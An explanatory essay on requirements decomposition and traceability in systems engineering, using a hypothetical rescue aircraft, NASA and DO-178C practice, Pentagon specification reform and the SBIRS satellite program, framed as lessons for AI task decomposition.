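# Requirements Decomposition and Traceability in Systems Engineering, and What They Offer AI Task Decomposition

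## From a stakeholder's need to a contractor's specification

Requirements decomposition is the practice of splitting what people want from a large system into smaller and smaller statements, until each describes something a single team can build and test. It belongs to systems engineering, the discipline of designing and managing complicated products such as spacecraft, aircraft and weapons as wholes. Engineers pair decomposition with traceability, the ability to follow recorded links from what people originally wanted to a test result and back. They need both because no person or firm can understand the whole of such a product. But dividing the work creates a risk that a system will pass every test its builders planned and still fail the people who asked for it. Developers of AI systems now face a similar risk when one AI agent splits a task and hands the parts to others.

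### Who asks and who builds

Users operate the finished system. The buyer, often a government department, pays for it and writes the main contract. The prime contractor signs that contract and is responsible for the whole product. Subcontractors supply the parts and may hire subcontractors of their own.

Engineers use "stakeholder" for anyone who is affected by a program or has an interest in it. "Customer" has a less fixed meaning. In the glossary of its systems engineering handbook, NASA applies the word to the end user, to an agent who buys on the end user's behalf, and to whoever requested a piece of technical work, and adds that every product in the hierarchy has a customer. A firm that makes a radar for a rescue aircraft therefore has a customer, but that customer is usually the prime contractor. The crew who will use the radar may be two or three contracts away.

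A large program can hardly avoid this distance. People who know how to build radars seldom know how to build wings, and a program that finished one part before starting the next would take decades. In a contract, a sensor maker can promise a stated range, which an inspector can check, but it can't sensibly promise that crews will find shipwrecked people, because that also depends on the aircraft, the crew and the weather. Dividing the work also lets engineers test a part on a bench years before the whole aircraft flies.

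### Needs, requirements and specifications

A stakeholder need is what users or buyers want to be able to do, stated in their own terms. A requirement turns some of that need into an obligation on the system that is definite enough to test, and engineers normally write it with the word "shall". *System Requirements Definition* (Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan), an article in an online reference work for systems engineers, illustrates the difference with a coffee maker. The user needs the machine to stop heating the water once it reaches the temperature they selected. The matching requirement is that the coffee maker shall stop the heating function at the selected brew temperature.

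The two sentences look almost alike, but Katz and colleagues warn that swapping the subject is not enough. Someone has to analyse what the machine must do, and one need may produce several requirements. In their example, the engineers set two brewing temperatures, 96°C and 100°C, each within two degrees. No user named those figures, which the engineers took from consumer surveys and safety regulations.

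A derived requirement is one that engineers work out from a higher-level requirement and assign to a part of the system. A specification is the set of requirements that a team or contractor must meet. NASA's handbook shows the step from one level to the next with a thrust vector controller, the device that swivels a rocket engine to steer the vehicle. The initial requirement is only that the controller shall provide control about the pitch and yaw axes. NASA then replaces it with four numerical requirements. The controller shall swivel the engine by up to 9 degrees, at up to 5 degrees per second, with a force of 40,000 pounds and a frequency response of 20 hertz, each within a stated tolerance. An engineer can check all four on a test stand, but none of them includes the controller's purpose, which is to steer the vehicle.

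That loss comes with making requirements testable. "The software shall process data quickly" can't be tested, so NASA's guidance for software projects has the team rewrite it to specify one gigabyte of satellite data within ten seconds under normal conditions. The new version can be tested, but a reader can no longer tell why the speed was needed. Partly for this reason, NASA asks engineers to record a rationale beside each requirement, including the assumptions behind it, and tells design teams to keep talking to stakeholders rather than rely solely on the requirements they receive.

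### A search at sea

Suppose a rescue service needs an aircraft that can find a person in 1,000 square kilometres of sea within three hours of reaching the search area, at least three times in four. The service set a deadline because people in the water do not survive long.

According to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026), the mathematics that connects this need to hardware began during the Second World War, when the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group started developing it to find hostile submarines, and maritime search missions drove much of its later development. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains it plainly for rescue planners, following the work of the mathematician B. O. Koopman.

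The first quantity is the sweep width, W. It is the width of the strip that a perfect sensor would have to clear to find as many objects as the real one does. A sensor that spots everything within 1 kilometre on either side of the aircraft has a sweep width of 2 kilometres, and so does one that spots half of everything within 2 kilometres on either side. Sweep width depends on the object and the conditions as well as the equipment, and for a small object it shrinks in rough seas.

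Koopman's formula for random search assumes that the person lies still and is equally likely to be anywhere in the area A, that different stretches of the aircraft's path fall independently of one another, and that the sensor always detects the person within W/2 of the path and never beyond.

Now cut a path of length L into n equal pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, so the chance that it passes over the person is WL/(nA), and the chance that it misses is 1 − WL/(nA). The search fails only if every piece misses, which happens with probability (1 − WL/(nA)) multiplied by itself n times. As n grows, that product approaches exp(−WL/A). The path length is speed v multiplied by time on station t, which gives the chance of finding the person, provided that the person is in the area at all:

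P = 1 − exp(−W v t / A)

With W = 2 km, v = 250 km/h and t = 3 h, the aircraft effectively sweeps 1,500 square kilometres. Dividing by the 1,000 square kilometres of sea gives 1.5, a ratio that search planners call coverage. P is then 1 − exp(−1.5), or about 0.78. This is slightly more than the 0.75 the rescue service asked for, so the design passes.

Real crews fly parallel lines, but the random-search formula is still a sensible choice here. The U.S. Coast Guard treats it as a lower bound on what an organised search should achieve, and as a fair estimate once drifting targets, navigation errors and distractions have disrupted the pattern, though a pattern that is systematically wrong for a moving target can do worse. The traditional planning curve, which assumes perfectly even tracks and a simple model of human eyesight, is much more optimistic. It gives a detection probability of about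 0.94 at a coverage of 1.5, and reaches 0.75 at a coverage of only 0.92, where random search needs 1.39. An engineer who trusted that curve could order an aircraft with a third less searching capacity and show on paper that it met the need. The Coast Guard found the curve generally too optimistic for poor conditions and for small objects, which would include a person's head above the waves.

Once the formula is settled, the prime contractor can divide the work. In this step, which Katz and colleagues call allocation, engineers identify the parts of the system that help meet a requirement and give each part its own requirement.

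| Who holds it | What they must achieve | How they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue service (the need) | Find a person in 1,000 km² of sea within three hours, at least three times in four | Repeated searches by ordinary crews |
| Prime contractor | Sweep an effective 1,500 km² in three hours | Calculation from the three numbers below, then trials of the whole aircraft |
| Sensor contractor | Sweep width W of at least 2 km | Passes over test targets at known distances |
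| Airframe maker | Search speed v of at least 250 km/h | Timed flight |
| Fuel-system team | Time on station t of at least 3 h | Endurance flight |

The three lower numbers form what engineers call a budget, a total that several parts share. Katz and colleagues point out that changing one budgeted value forces a change to another. This budget has little slack. If only one number falls 7 percent short, P stays above 0.75, but if all three teams fall 3 percent short, P drops to 0.746 and the aircraft does not meet the need.

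Suppose instead that the sensor contractor can manage only 1.8 kilometres. The fuel-system team cannot make up the difference, because the rescue service's deadline caps the search at three hours, so the airframe maker would have to raise the speed to about 257 km/h. Even that may be too low. In the Coast Guard's model of human lookouts, sweep width is inversely proportional to the square root of the aircraft's speed, because a faster aircraft keeps each patch of sea in view for less time. If the sensor behaves the same way, the aircraft needs about 264 km/h. The sensor contractor's number therefore depends on the airframe maker's, and a specification that demands a 2-kilometre sweep width without naming a speed is incomplete. The prime contractor has to catch this, because neither firm has a reason to do this calculation.

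### Building it right and building the right thing

Verification is checking that the product meets its specification, and validation is checking that it does what its users need in real use. The software engineer Barry Boehm, then at the US company TRW, phrased the distinction as the two questions most engineers learn, which textbooks trace to *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (Boehm, 1984). The verification question is "Am I building the product right?" and the validation question is "Am I building the right product?"

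The formal definitions in the same article are less strict than the informal questions. Lecture slides from UC Irvine reproduce the definition of validation as evaluating the software at the end of development "to ensure compliance with software requirements". Read literally, that definition would let a mistaken requirement pass both verification and validation, since the finished software would comply with it. Current practice at NASA follows the stricter informal question, requiring validation to show that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment.

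Verification and validation also differ in who carries them out and where. The developer often does the verification, and NASA describes verification tests as instrumented and run by engineers and technicians in a controlled setting, which makes failures easier to analyse. In validation testing, typical users try the product under realistic or simulated conditions. For the rescue aircraft, verifying the sensor might take a few days of flying past buoys. Validating the aircraft would mean sending ordinary crews to search 1,000 square kilometres of water for a dummy and counting how often they found it in time.

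Testers would need roughly 180 searches to tell an aircraft that succeeds 78 percent of the time from one that succeeds 70 percent of the time, if they accept a 5 percent risk of rejecting the good aircraft and a 20 percent risk of passing the bad one. Many of those searches would last the full three hours. A program short of money would understandably prefer to check the three component numbers and multiply them. NASA advises starting validation early, on models and prototypes, while a change of direction is still cheap, though a model can only include the conditions its builders thought of.

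### The problem, and four answers to it

Once the subcontracts are in place, each team works to its own number. The sensor contractor's engineers can reach 2 kilometres, pass their test and collect their payment without ever learning that the figure came from a three-in-four chance of saving someone. If the figure is wrong, or was right only for calm water, nothing in their contract gives them cause to notice. The same goes for the airframe maker and the fuel-system team. Only at the top does anyone hold the original need, and the people there see the parts mostly through reports that each one has met its specification. Nobody below them works to the rescue. Engineers, buyers and testers have proposed four main ways to keep the need from getting lost:

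- Trace every requirement, usually in a matrix, up to the need that justifies it and down to the test that checks it.
- Specify only performance, and leave the design to the contractor, who knows more about it than the buyer does.
- Judge by the mission, so that rescues (a measure of effectiveness) count for more than sweep widths (a measure of performance).
- Fix fewer requirements at the start, deliver something early and revise it after people have used it.

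## The case for tracing every requirement

People who favour tracing every requirement think programs usually lose sight of a need through many small omissions that each seemed harmless, such as a sensor contract that states a sweep width but not the reason for it. NASA warns in its handbook chapter *4.2 Technical Requirements Definition* that the reason for a requirement "may be lost if not recorded". The remedy is to record every step from the need to the test result and then check the records for gaps.

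The International Council on Systems Engineering, the discipline's professional society, gives much the same advice, and aviation regulators expect firms that write airliner software to follow it. The practice also suits regulators because they can review the records instead of attending every design meeting.

### From missiles to a written procedure

The practice grew out of the US Air Force's ballistic missile programs. In January 1955, according to a chronology in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force gave the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation a contract for the technical direction and systems engineering of its intercontinental missile program. The engineers decomposed some missiles more fully than others. Atlas used rocket engines that earlier programs had nearly finished developing, so its designers worked partly from existing parts. The magazine considers Titan and Minuteman the true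 examples of systems engineering.

Air Force Systems Command later put the method into a manual, AFSCM 375-5. The manual describes a common analysis that leads to performance requirements for the whole system, and a "road map" that lists engineering actions in order. In 1969 the Air Force issued MIL-STD-499, a standard that a buyer could write into a contract. *MIL-STD-499 Revision A* (1974) has a section on technical performance measurement, in which engineers compare a few critical numbers with their planned values as the design matures. DOD-STD-2167A, the Pentagon's 1988 software standard, required contractors to document how their software requirements traced to the system specification.

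### How NASA does it

NASA publishes its own procedure in enough detail to follow on the rescue aircraft.

The team begins by gathering stakeholder expectations, which cover what the rescue service wants and what limits the design must respect, and agrees on a fixed version with the service. Engineers call this version a baseline, and nobody may change it without formal approval. It comes with a concept of operations, which describes how crews will use the aircraft from the emergency call to the flight home, and measures of effectiveness, which are the results by which the service will judge the project. The obvious measure here is the share of people found in time.

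Next the team writes the technical requirements, with only one "shall" in each sentence. Before anyone designs to them, NASA has reviewers check that they are properly written, technically correct, acceptable to stakeholders, feasible, verifiable, and free of duplication and needless detail. To decide whether a requirement is technically correct, the reviewers check that it traces in both directions to the agreed expectations and rests on valid assumptions. The rescue service can therefore review the requirement that the aircraft shall sweep an effective 1,500 square kilometres in three hours, but its officers may not recognise that this is meant to provide a three-in-four chance of a rescue.

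In logical decomposition, the team works out what the aircraft must do before deciding what to build it from. The aircraft has to reach the search area, cover it, detect a person, confirm the sighting and report the position, and the team divides the requirements among these functions. The engineers then reach a design solution by comparing ways to carry out the functions, perhaps an infrared camera against a radar, or a slow aircraft that sees more against a fast one that covers more ground, and choosing one. They write a specification for each part. The sensor contractor treats its specification as a new set of expectations and repeats the four steps for the lens and the detector. Each team stops splitting when it has something it can build, buy or reuse.

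The contractors then work back up from the components. The sensor contractor joins the lens to the detector (integration), then verifies and validates the result. The prime contractor does the same with the sensor, the airframe and the fuel system, and finally rescue crews try the whole aircraft.

Validation at every level can catch a misunderstanding years before the first flight, but the sensor contractor validates its product against what its own customer, the prime contractor, wants. If the prime contractor's engineers were thinking of calm water when they asked for 2 kilometres, a sensor that achieves 2 kilometres over calm water passes both verification and validation. The rescuers judge only the finished aircraft, unless someone brings them in earlier.

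### What engineers write down

Each requirement gets an identifying number, a source, a rationale, an owner and a verification method. The source is usually a higher-level requirement, called the parent. The owner is the person or group who maintains the wording and approves changes to it. For software, NASA's *SWE-052*, a traceability rule with guidance, recommends starting the record at the beginning of a project, using numbers that show the hierarchy, and listing a requirement once even if it has several parents.

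The rationale best preserves the need behind a requirement. For the sweep width, it might read: "At 250 km/h for three hours, this width gives a three-in-four chance of finding a person in 1,000 km², by the random-search formula." A sensor engineer who reads that can see that the width depends on the aircraft's speed and would know to object if the speed changed. NASA wants the rationale to include assumptions (for instance, that a separate technology program will succeed), how the requirement relates to the way people will use the product, and any earlier design decision that limited the choice. If a requirement dictates one way of building something, the writer has to explain why.

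NASA recognises four verification methods. In a test, engineers operate the product and collect detailed data, as when they fly the sensor past buoys at known distances. In an analysis, they calculate or simulate the result, usually because a direct trial would be too expensive or dangerous. In an inspection, they look at or measure the product, which is enough to check the width of a door. In a demonstration, they operate the product to show that it can do something but don't collect detailed data, as when a pilot in a survival suit reaches every switch. Engineers choose the method while writing the requirement, partly to catch bad wording. If none of the four methods fits, nobody will be able to show that the product complies.

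### What a broken link reveals

NASA requires its projects to maintain traceability in both directions, from stakeholder expectations through product and component requirements to design documents and test procedures. Engineers can follow the links downward to check whether each need has been addressed, and upward to check whether each piece of work has a purpose.

Suppose the rescue aircraft's engineers draft their records and find three gaps. The rescue service wants the crew to tell lifeboats where the person is, but no requirement covers this need. Someone forgot to write one, and without the check the crew might have discovered the omission during the first real rescue. The requirement for three hours on station has no test. The fuel system may well last that long, but nobody has proved it.

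The third gap is a requirement for a rear door at least 1.2 metres wide, which has no parent. People usually take this to mean that the door is unneeded work that adds weight, cost and another part that can fail. NASA's software guidance calls such an item an "orphan" and tells the team to discuss it before removing it. In this case, an engineer might remember a meeting where the rescue service asked to drop life rafts. The team would then keep the door and add the need it serves to the records.

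The links also help engineers find what a proposed change would affect. But NASA calls maintaining them labour-intensive and advises giving the job to a named person, and researchers have since run experiments on whether the effort is worthwhile.

*SWE-052* lists six traceability links, and NASA's most critical software must have them all, including the links from requirements to system hazards and from design to code. Class D, which covers lower-consequence research and engineering software, may omit the link to higher-level requirements but not the link to verification. For this class, then, NASA treats the test for a requirement as more important to record than the reason for it. That may be sensible for a small research tool, but a team that made the same choice on the rescue aircraft would know that its sensor had passed its tests but have no record of what the sensor was for.

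### Requirements without a parent in airliner software

Orphans need more careful treatment in airliner software, because programmers often have good reasons to add behaviour that nobody above them requested. The main standard, DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, has two levels of software requirement. In Wong's interview *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, who heads the avionics firm Verocel, explains that high-level requirements describe how the software should behave at its boundary with the rest of the system. Engineers refine these into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from directly.

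DO-178C calls a requirement "derived" if it does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement, or if it adds behaviour beyond what the higher level specifies. The term usually means almost the opposite, so "parentless requirement" is a clearer name here.

Suppose the rescue aircraft's infrared camera sometimes freezes, so the programmers add a requirement that the software shall restart the camera if no image arrives for two seconds. No one at the system level asked for this, because no one there knew about the fault. The idea is good, but the restart blanks the cockpit display for ten seconds, and that display also shows the aircraft's height above the water. A programmer who sees only the camera software can't know that this could be dangerous.

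Hardware AI Review's guide for newcomers, *The Part Most Startups Get Wrong*, explains that DO-178C lets developers write parentless requirements but requires them to label these and feed them back into the safety assessment, since they can change its conclusions about the whole system. *DO-178C Software Requirements for Avionics Engineers and Managers*, from the training firm AFuzion, notes that such requirements need extra safety review. A comparison of DO-178C with its predecessor by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists a section on information that passes from the software work back to the system level.

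Under NASA's guidance, teams should justify a requirement that has no direct parent, but they may also trace it to a general entry such as "system implementation". That fills the empty cell without explaining the requirement's purpose. A DO-178C label seems better than this option because it keeps the gap visible and brings it to someone who can judge the consequences.

It also depends heavily on the people who set the top-level requirements. An FAA report that reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C says the standard places "foundational reliance" on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. If those requirements are wrong, programmers can follow the standard and still produce software that does the wrong thing. The risk has probably grown as aircraft systems have become more connected. Another report for the FAA, on shortcomings in how the industry defines and checks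 requirements, explains that early digital avionics automated single functions with little connection between them, while today's can be highly integrated across systems. When several firms' software shares one display, a requirement that is harmless in each firm's specification can still cause problems in the cockpit.

### A complete matrix for the rescue aircraft

Engineers usually collect the links in a trace matrix, a table with one row for each requirement. After the team repairs the three gaps, the rescue aircraft has three needs. N1 is the original search need, with its three-hour deadline and its three-in-four chance. N2 is to tell lifeboats where the person is, and N3 is to drop a life raft. Suppose the contractors then build the aircraft and record these results.

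| No. | Requirement | Parent | Method | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Sweep an effective 1,500 km² in three hours | N1 | Analysis | W × v × 3 h, from measured values | 1,607 km², pass |
| C1 | Sensor sweep width of at least 2 km at search speed | S1 | Test | Passes over test targets | 2.1 km, pass |
| C2 | Search speed of at least 250 km/h | S1 | Test | Timed flight | 255 km/h, pass |
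| C3 | At least 3 h on station | S1 | Test | Endurance flight | 3.2 h, pass |
| S2 | Send a position to a lifeboat 50 km away | N2 | Demonstration | Crew sends a position to a lifeboat | Received, pass |
| S3 | Rear door at least 1.2 m wide | N3 | Inspection | Tape measure | 1.25 m, pass |

Every need has a child requirement, and every requirement has a parent, a verification method and a passing result. Measured by filled cells, the matrix is 100 percent complete. The random-search formula gives the aircraft a detection probability of 0.80, above the 0.75 that the rescue service asked for.

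But the table doesn't cover the state of the sea. The sensor contractor flew its passes on a calm day, which C1 allowed because it doesn't specify the conditions. Suppose that rough water halves the sweep width for something as small as a swimmer's head. The aircraft would then sweep about 803 square kilometres in three hours, and its chance of finding the person would fall to 0.55. If half of all emergencies happened in such seas, it would find about 68 percent of people over a year, failing to meet the need despite having passed every check. Even a 14 percent loss of the measured sweep width would bring the chance below three in four.

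The matrix can't show this, because a trace link records only that two statements are connected. Whether the lower statements are enough to secure the higher one depends on how the engineers derived them. SEBoK's *Stakeholder Requirements Definition* separates a requirement that passes directly to a part, such as the colour of the paint, from one that engineers distribute across several parts. The matrix records both kinds of link the same way, as a number in the parent column. If the aircraft must be orange and the paint is orange, the link is enough. But to know whether C1, C2 and C3 secure S1, someone has to multiply them together, and S1 secures N1 only if the random-search formula holds and the sweep width was right on the day.

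Deleting a row shows the same problem. Without C3, every remaining requirement still has a parent and a test, and S1 still has children, so the matrix is still complete. But an aircraft that could stay for only one hour would have about a 41 percent chance of finding the person. An engineer would notice the missing time by doing the calculation in row S1, but not by marking S1 as passed because all its children had passed, which is a tempting shortcut late in a program.

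A supporter of tracing can rightly reply that NASA's procedure includes more than the matrix. The concept of operations should describe the weather that crews fly in, reviewers should ask whether the assumptions are valid, and a requirement that named a sea state would have exposed the problem in the sensor test. But this protection comes from reviewers who know about the sea. The matrix shows them which requirement to question, but it gives them no reason to question a row with no empty cells.

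### What happened before the specification

N1 is at the top of the matrix and has no parent, but someone still had to choose its figures of three hours and three times in four. Gotel and Finkelstein, two researchers at Imperial College, studied that earlier stage in *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994). They defined traceability as the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement, and they divided that life at the point where the requirement enters the specification. A trace matrix is made for following a requirement from the specification into design and test, so engineers need a different kind of record to follow it back to the people, meetings and documents it came from.

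In empirical work with more than 100 practitioners, they found that most problems blamed on poor traceability came from inadequate tracing of the stage before the specification. The finding describes software and systems work of the early 1990s, and the tools have improved a good deal since then. Still, it counts against treating a full matrix as the answer, because the matrix doesn't cover the stage where most of the trouble lay.

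This could happen on the rescue aircraft. Suppose the rescue service first asked to find people nine times in ten but settled for three in four when it saw the price, since by the random-search formula nine in ten takes about 66 percent more searching capacity. Suppose also that the prime contractor judged what sweep width was feasible from a trial in a sheltered bay. Three years later the sensor contractor asks to deliver 1.8 kilometres instead of 2. The engineers can use the matrix to trace C1 up to S1 and N1, but no further. They can't tell whether three in four was a comfortable target or the least the service could accept, and the officer who agreed to it may have retired.

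The advice to keep such information was not new in 1994. The IEEE had stated in a 1984 standard that a software specification is traceable only if the origin of each requirement is clear. Researchers have mostly studied how to trace requirements to design and code instead. Finkelstein, in *Tracing Back from Requirements*, complained that people discussed the path from design to specification at length, but the path from the specification back to its origins much less. Three decades later, Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle (2024) reviewed 77 articles from 1992 to 2022 on tracing requirements to origins such as interviews, meeting records and older systems. They reported that the subject had still received much less research than tracing to code and other later products.

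Part of the reason is that a test procedure has a number that a link can point to, while a remark in a meeting has none unless somebody writes it down. NASA lists interviews, surveys and observation among the possible sources of a software requirement, so a team could enter "interview with lifeboat crew" as a source. It could also write "measured in a sheltered bay" in the rationale for the sweep width, and a reader who had flown over the North Sea in winter might object. But nobody has to test a rationale, and an automatic check for completeness will also accept "see meeting notes".

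## The case for specifying performance and leaving the design to the contractor

A trace matrix can preserve a bad design as well as a good one. Suppose the rescue service's crews liked the infrared camera on their old aircraft, and an official copies its 150-millimetre lens into the new specification. An engineer links the lens to the search need, and an inspector measures it on delivery. If another firm has meanwhile built a radar that spots swimmers at twice the distance, that firm can't bid, because the specification requires a lens.

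Supporters of performance specifications blame the buyer for this. A design specification tells a contractor how to make the product, while a performance specification states the results the buyer requires and leaves the design to the contractor. Supporters argue that a design specification limits the contractor to the best design its writers knew at the time, and that a contractor can follow it exactly and be paid without solving the buyer's problem. They would rather ask the sensor firm for a sweep width of 2 kilometres and let its engineers, who know more about sensors than officials do, choose between a camera and a radar.

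William Perry, the US Secretary of Defense from 1994 to 1997, made a broader version of the argument. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement*, he said that detailed military specifications had cut the defense industry off from the rest of American business, so the Pentagon paid more, waited longer and got older technology than commercial customers did. The Department of Defense's *Embracing World Class Standards*, a speech from the same period, promised that performance specifications would give suppliers "the greatest possible latitude for innovation", though only "when written properly".

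### A recipe for brownies

The Department of Defense used to buy chocolate-covered brownies for field rations under specification MIL-C-44072C, *Cookies, Oatmeal; and Brownies; Cocolate [sic] Covered* (1990). The specification contains both performance requirements and design requirements for the same brownie.

| Subject | Instruction to the bakery | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing and texture | "Whip eggs in large bowl on high speed until light and fluffy" | "Firm but not hard" |
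| Weight | Pour the batter so that each uncoated brownie weighs about 35 grams | Each coated brownie weighs at least 46 grams |
| Nuts | At least 90 percent of walnut pieces, by weight, pass through a 4/16-inch screen, and at most 1 percent through a 2/16-inch screen | No stale, rancid or other foreign flavour |
| Coating | At least 30 percent added fat and at most 48.5 percent sugar | After two hours at 100°F and about an hour's cooling, the brownie comes out of its bag with the coating intact |

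The specification allowed the bakery to depart from the mixing steps if the finished brownies passed, but not from the formula of 23 parts sugar to 21 parts flour and 5.5 parts cocoa. A bakery with a better recipe could not use it. The last column alone would make a fair performance specification.

The Pentagon later moved towards that form, covering brownies in a performance-based contract requirement, *Cakes, Brownies, Muffin Tops and Filled Cakes, Packaged in a Flexible Pouch* (Department of Defense, 2013). The change did not necessarily make the requirements shorter. *Brownie Specifications* (Brown, 2019), a public records request, quotes a 2010 radio report that the updated requirements ran to 31 pages, partly because they covered more kinds of cake. A buyer who doesn't specify the recipe still has to describe every property that matters and how inspectors will check it.

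### Who pays when the specification is wrong

When a contractor follows a customer's faulty design exactly, someone has to pay for the resulting defects. To decide who, American courts start from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. A six-foot brick sewer crossed the site, so the government's plans required him to move a section of it and specified the new section's dimensions, materials and location. He followed the plans, and the government accepted the work.

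About a year later, heavy rain during a high tide burst the relocated sewer in several places and flooded the excavation. Investigators found a dam about five feet high in a connecting sewer, which had diverted most of the water into the one Spearin had moved. Neither the city's plans nor the Navy's showed the dam. Restoring the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875, but Spearin and the Navy argued for fifteen months over who was responsible, and the Navy then cancelled the contract.

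The Court sided with Spearin. A contractor who must build to the owner's plans, Justice Brandeis wrote, "will not be responsible for the consequences of defects in the plans and specifications". By prescribing the sewer, the government had given an implied warranty that a sewer built that way would be adequate. General clauses in the contract required Spearin to examine the site and check the plans, but the Court held that these did not oblige him to judge whether the plans would achieve their purpose. He recovered $141,180.86, which covered his unreimbursed spending and $60,000 in lost profit.

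A performance specification shifts this risk to the contractor. The Court noted in the same opinion that someone who agrees to do something possible for a fixed sum gets no extra money if it proves harder than expected. On the rescue aircraft, if the buyer specifies the 150-millimetre lens and the camera achieves a sweep width of only 1.4 kilometres, the buyer pays for a new design. If the buyer instead specifies a sweep width of 2 kilometres, the sensor firm has to improve its product at its own expense until it meets that requirement. Syfert's *United States v. Spearin*, a legal citation tracker, lists decisions from 2025 that still apply the doctrine.

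In real contracts, the division of responsibility is often unclear. After a bad batch under the 1990 brownie specification, the parties would first have to settle whether the government's recipe or the bakery's baking was at fault. The risk also shifts to the contractor only if it has promised a fixed price. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, which buyers often choose when nobody knows how difficult the development will be, the government pays for both the first attempt and the redesign.

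### What Perry ordered

By 1994 the Pentagon had been trying for more than 20 years to rely less on military specifications, "with only modest success", according to *Acquisition Reform* (1994) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A Department of Defense team drew up 24 recommendations for a new attempt, and on 29 June 1994 Perry adopted the main ones in the department's memorandum *Specifications & Standards* (1994).

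Perry required program offices to use a performance specification wherever practicable when buying new systems, major modifications, upgrades or commercial products. Otherwise they had to use a non-government standard, such as one from an industry body. They could cite a military specification only "as a last resort, with an appropriate waiver", if no acceptable non-government standard existed or the alternatives were not cost-effective.

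A program office normally applied for a waiver to its milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program may enter its next phase. For the largest programs, the acquisition chief of the military service could grant it. A waiver could cover a single item or a class of items, for up to two years. Offices did not need a waiver to reorder something already in the inventory. Perry left the standards for naval nuclear propulsion to the director of that program.

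Perry also limited the obligations that arise when one specification cites another. The brownie document, for example, cites grading standards for three kinds of nut and a military standard for sampling. In production contracts, Perry made binding only the specifications named in the contract and the documents that the product specifications cited directly. Documents further down the chain became guidance, as did standards for how firms managed their work or ran their factories. A later Department of Defense memorandum extended the change to existing contracts, one whole facility at a time, because running separate systems for separate government contracts in the same factory was inefficient.

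Perry told the services to reduce direct oversight by replacing some government testing and inspection with controls over the contractor's processes. He also told managers to challenge requirements, because the problem of unique military systems "is rooted in the requirements determination phase", not in the standards. But the memorandum contained far more detailed rules about standards than about choosing better requirements.

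At a National Academies workshop, a speaker named Lowell complained that people had misinterpreted the memorandum as a plan to get rid of all military specifications. The reform did not go that far. According to the Defense Standardization Program Office's *Defense Standardization Program Journal* (2001), the services and agencies had reviewed more than 29,000 specifications and standards by the time the reform ended in early 2001. They had cancelled more than 9,600, replacing 3,500 of those with industry standards, performance specifications or handbooks. They had closed another 8,100 to new designs, keeping them only to support older equipment. That left roughly 11,000, or nearly two in five.

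The official counts differ. A copy of a Pentagon guide on the website eMilSpec lists the 3,500 in addition to the 9,600, which would bring the number cancelled to about 13,100. The journal's count is slightly more reliable because it was published as the reform ended.

### What the reform saved

The Los Angeles Times reported that Perry intended to save billions of dollars a year. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) put the expected saving at close to $1 billion a year. Neither figure measures what the Pentagon actually saved.

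The Defense Standardization Program Office asked the contractor Litton/PRC to find out whether the change was being put into practice. The researchers examined 25 solicitations from two weeks in June 1998, for products and services ranging from hay balers to hypersonic weapons, and judged that 22 described what the government wanted in performance terms. They had only anecdotes about whether this was leading to better purchases, and concluded that nobody could give a definite answer until many more acquisitions had finished.

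The reform also cost money. *Reforming Mil-Specs* (Lorell, Drezner and Lowell, 2001) examined why the Navy had missed both its budget and its deadline for the work. By 2001 the Pentagon had good evidence that its buyers were writing requirements differently, but little about how this had affected the products.

### Total responsibility on a missile-warning satellite

For some satellites, the Air Force not only specified results but also gave the prime contractor total system performance responsibility. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2003) describes this as a contract condition that makes the prime contractor responsible for integrating an entire weapon system. The government would then receive a system that met the specified performance requirements, without having to manage the integration itself.

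The Air Force applied the condition to the Space-Based Infrared System, or SBIRS, which it began in 1996 to detect the heat of missile launches with sensors in space. The part called SBIRS High was to replace satellites that had given early warning for more than 30 years. The Air Force expected to have it in service by 2004. Lockheed Martin was the prime contractor, under a development contract estimated at $1.8 billion.

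In autumn 2001 officials found that the program would cost at least $2 billion more than planned, a 70 percent rise in unit cost. When unit cost grows by 25 percent, US law requires the Secretary of Defense to certify to Congress that the program should continue. The Pentagon did so in May 2002. That August the Air Force restructured the contract, raising its value to $4.4 billion, and delayed the first launch of a geosynchronous satellite from September 2004 to October 2006. It also removed total system performance responsibility from the contract.

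The program did not meet the new plan either. GAO's *Space Acquisitions* (2017) put the eventual cost growth at nearly 300 percent and the launch delay at roughly nine years.

An independent review team, which the Air Force and Lockheed Martin set up in 2001, concluded that people on the program had not properly understood or applied the policy and had repeatedly asked the contractor to do work under it without the proper approvals. Nobody had clearly defined or prioritized the requirements below the top-level document, so the contractor refined them as it went along. The program made 94 changes to its requirements before the restructuring. In effect, the government had handed over the decomposition as well as the design, and it had few ways to notice when the decomposition went wrong.

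The consequences appeared in the first sensor, for which managers had cut back on detailed design analysis and component testing to gain efficiency. In system tests late in 2002, engineers found serious deficiencies, including electromagnetic interference. Lockheed Martin identified 148 frequencies at which the sensor exceeded its host satellite's limits, enough to put the satellite's mission at risk. Engineers made 39 design modifications, and delivery, already a year late, slipped another ten months.

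Lockheed Martin was formally responsible for the result, but the contract reimbursed its costs and added an award fee, so the government bore much of the cost of the problems. Under a fixed-price contract, the company would have had a strong reason to run the missing component tests.

### Whether the reform failed

The Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (May 2003) examined SBIRS and other space programs. The task force, led by A. Thomas Young and known as the Young panel, found that total system performance responsibility had marginalised the government's program managers and replaced "oversight" with "insight". It also found that the acquisition reforms of the 1990s had "inordinately devalued" the government's systems engineers. Too few remained who could assess requirements, compare designs or supervise a contractor's engineering.

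A critic of Perry's approach can read this as a failure of the reform, because some of the work got worse after the government stopped telling contractors how to do it. A defender can reply that performance specifications were never fairly tested, because the Pentagon cut oversight and let its engineering skill decline in the same years.

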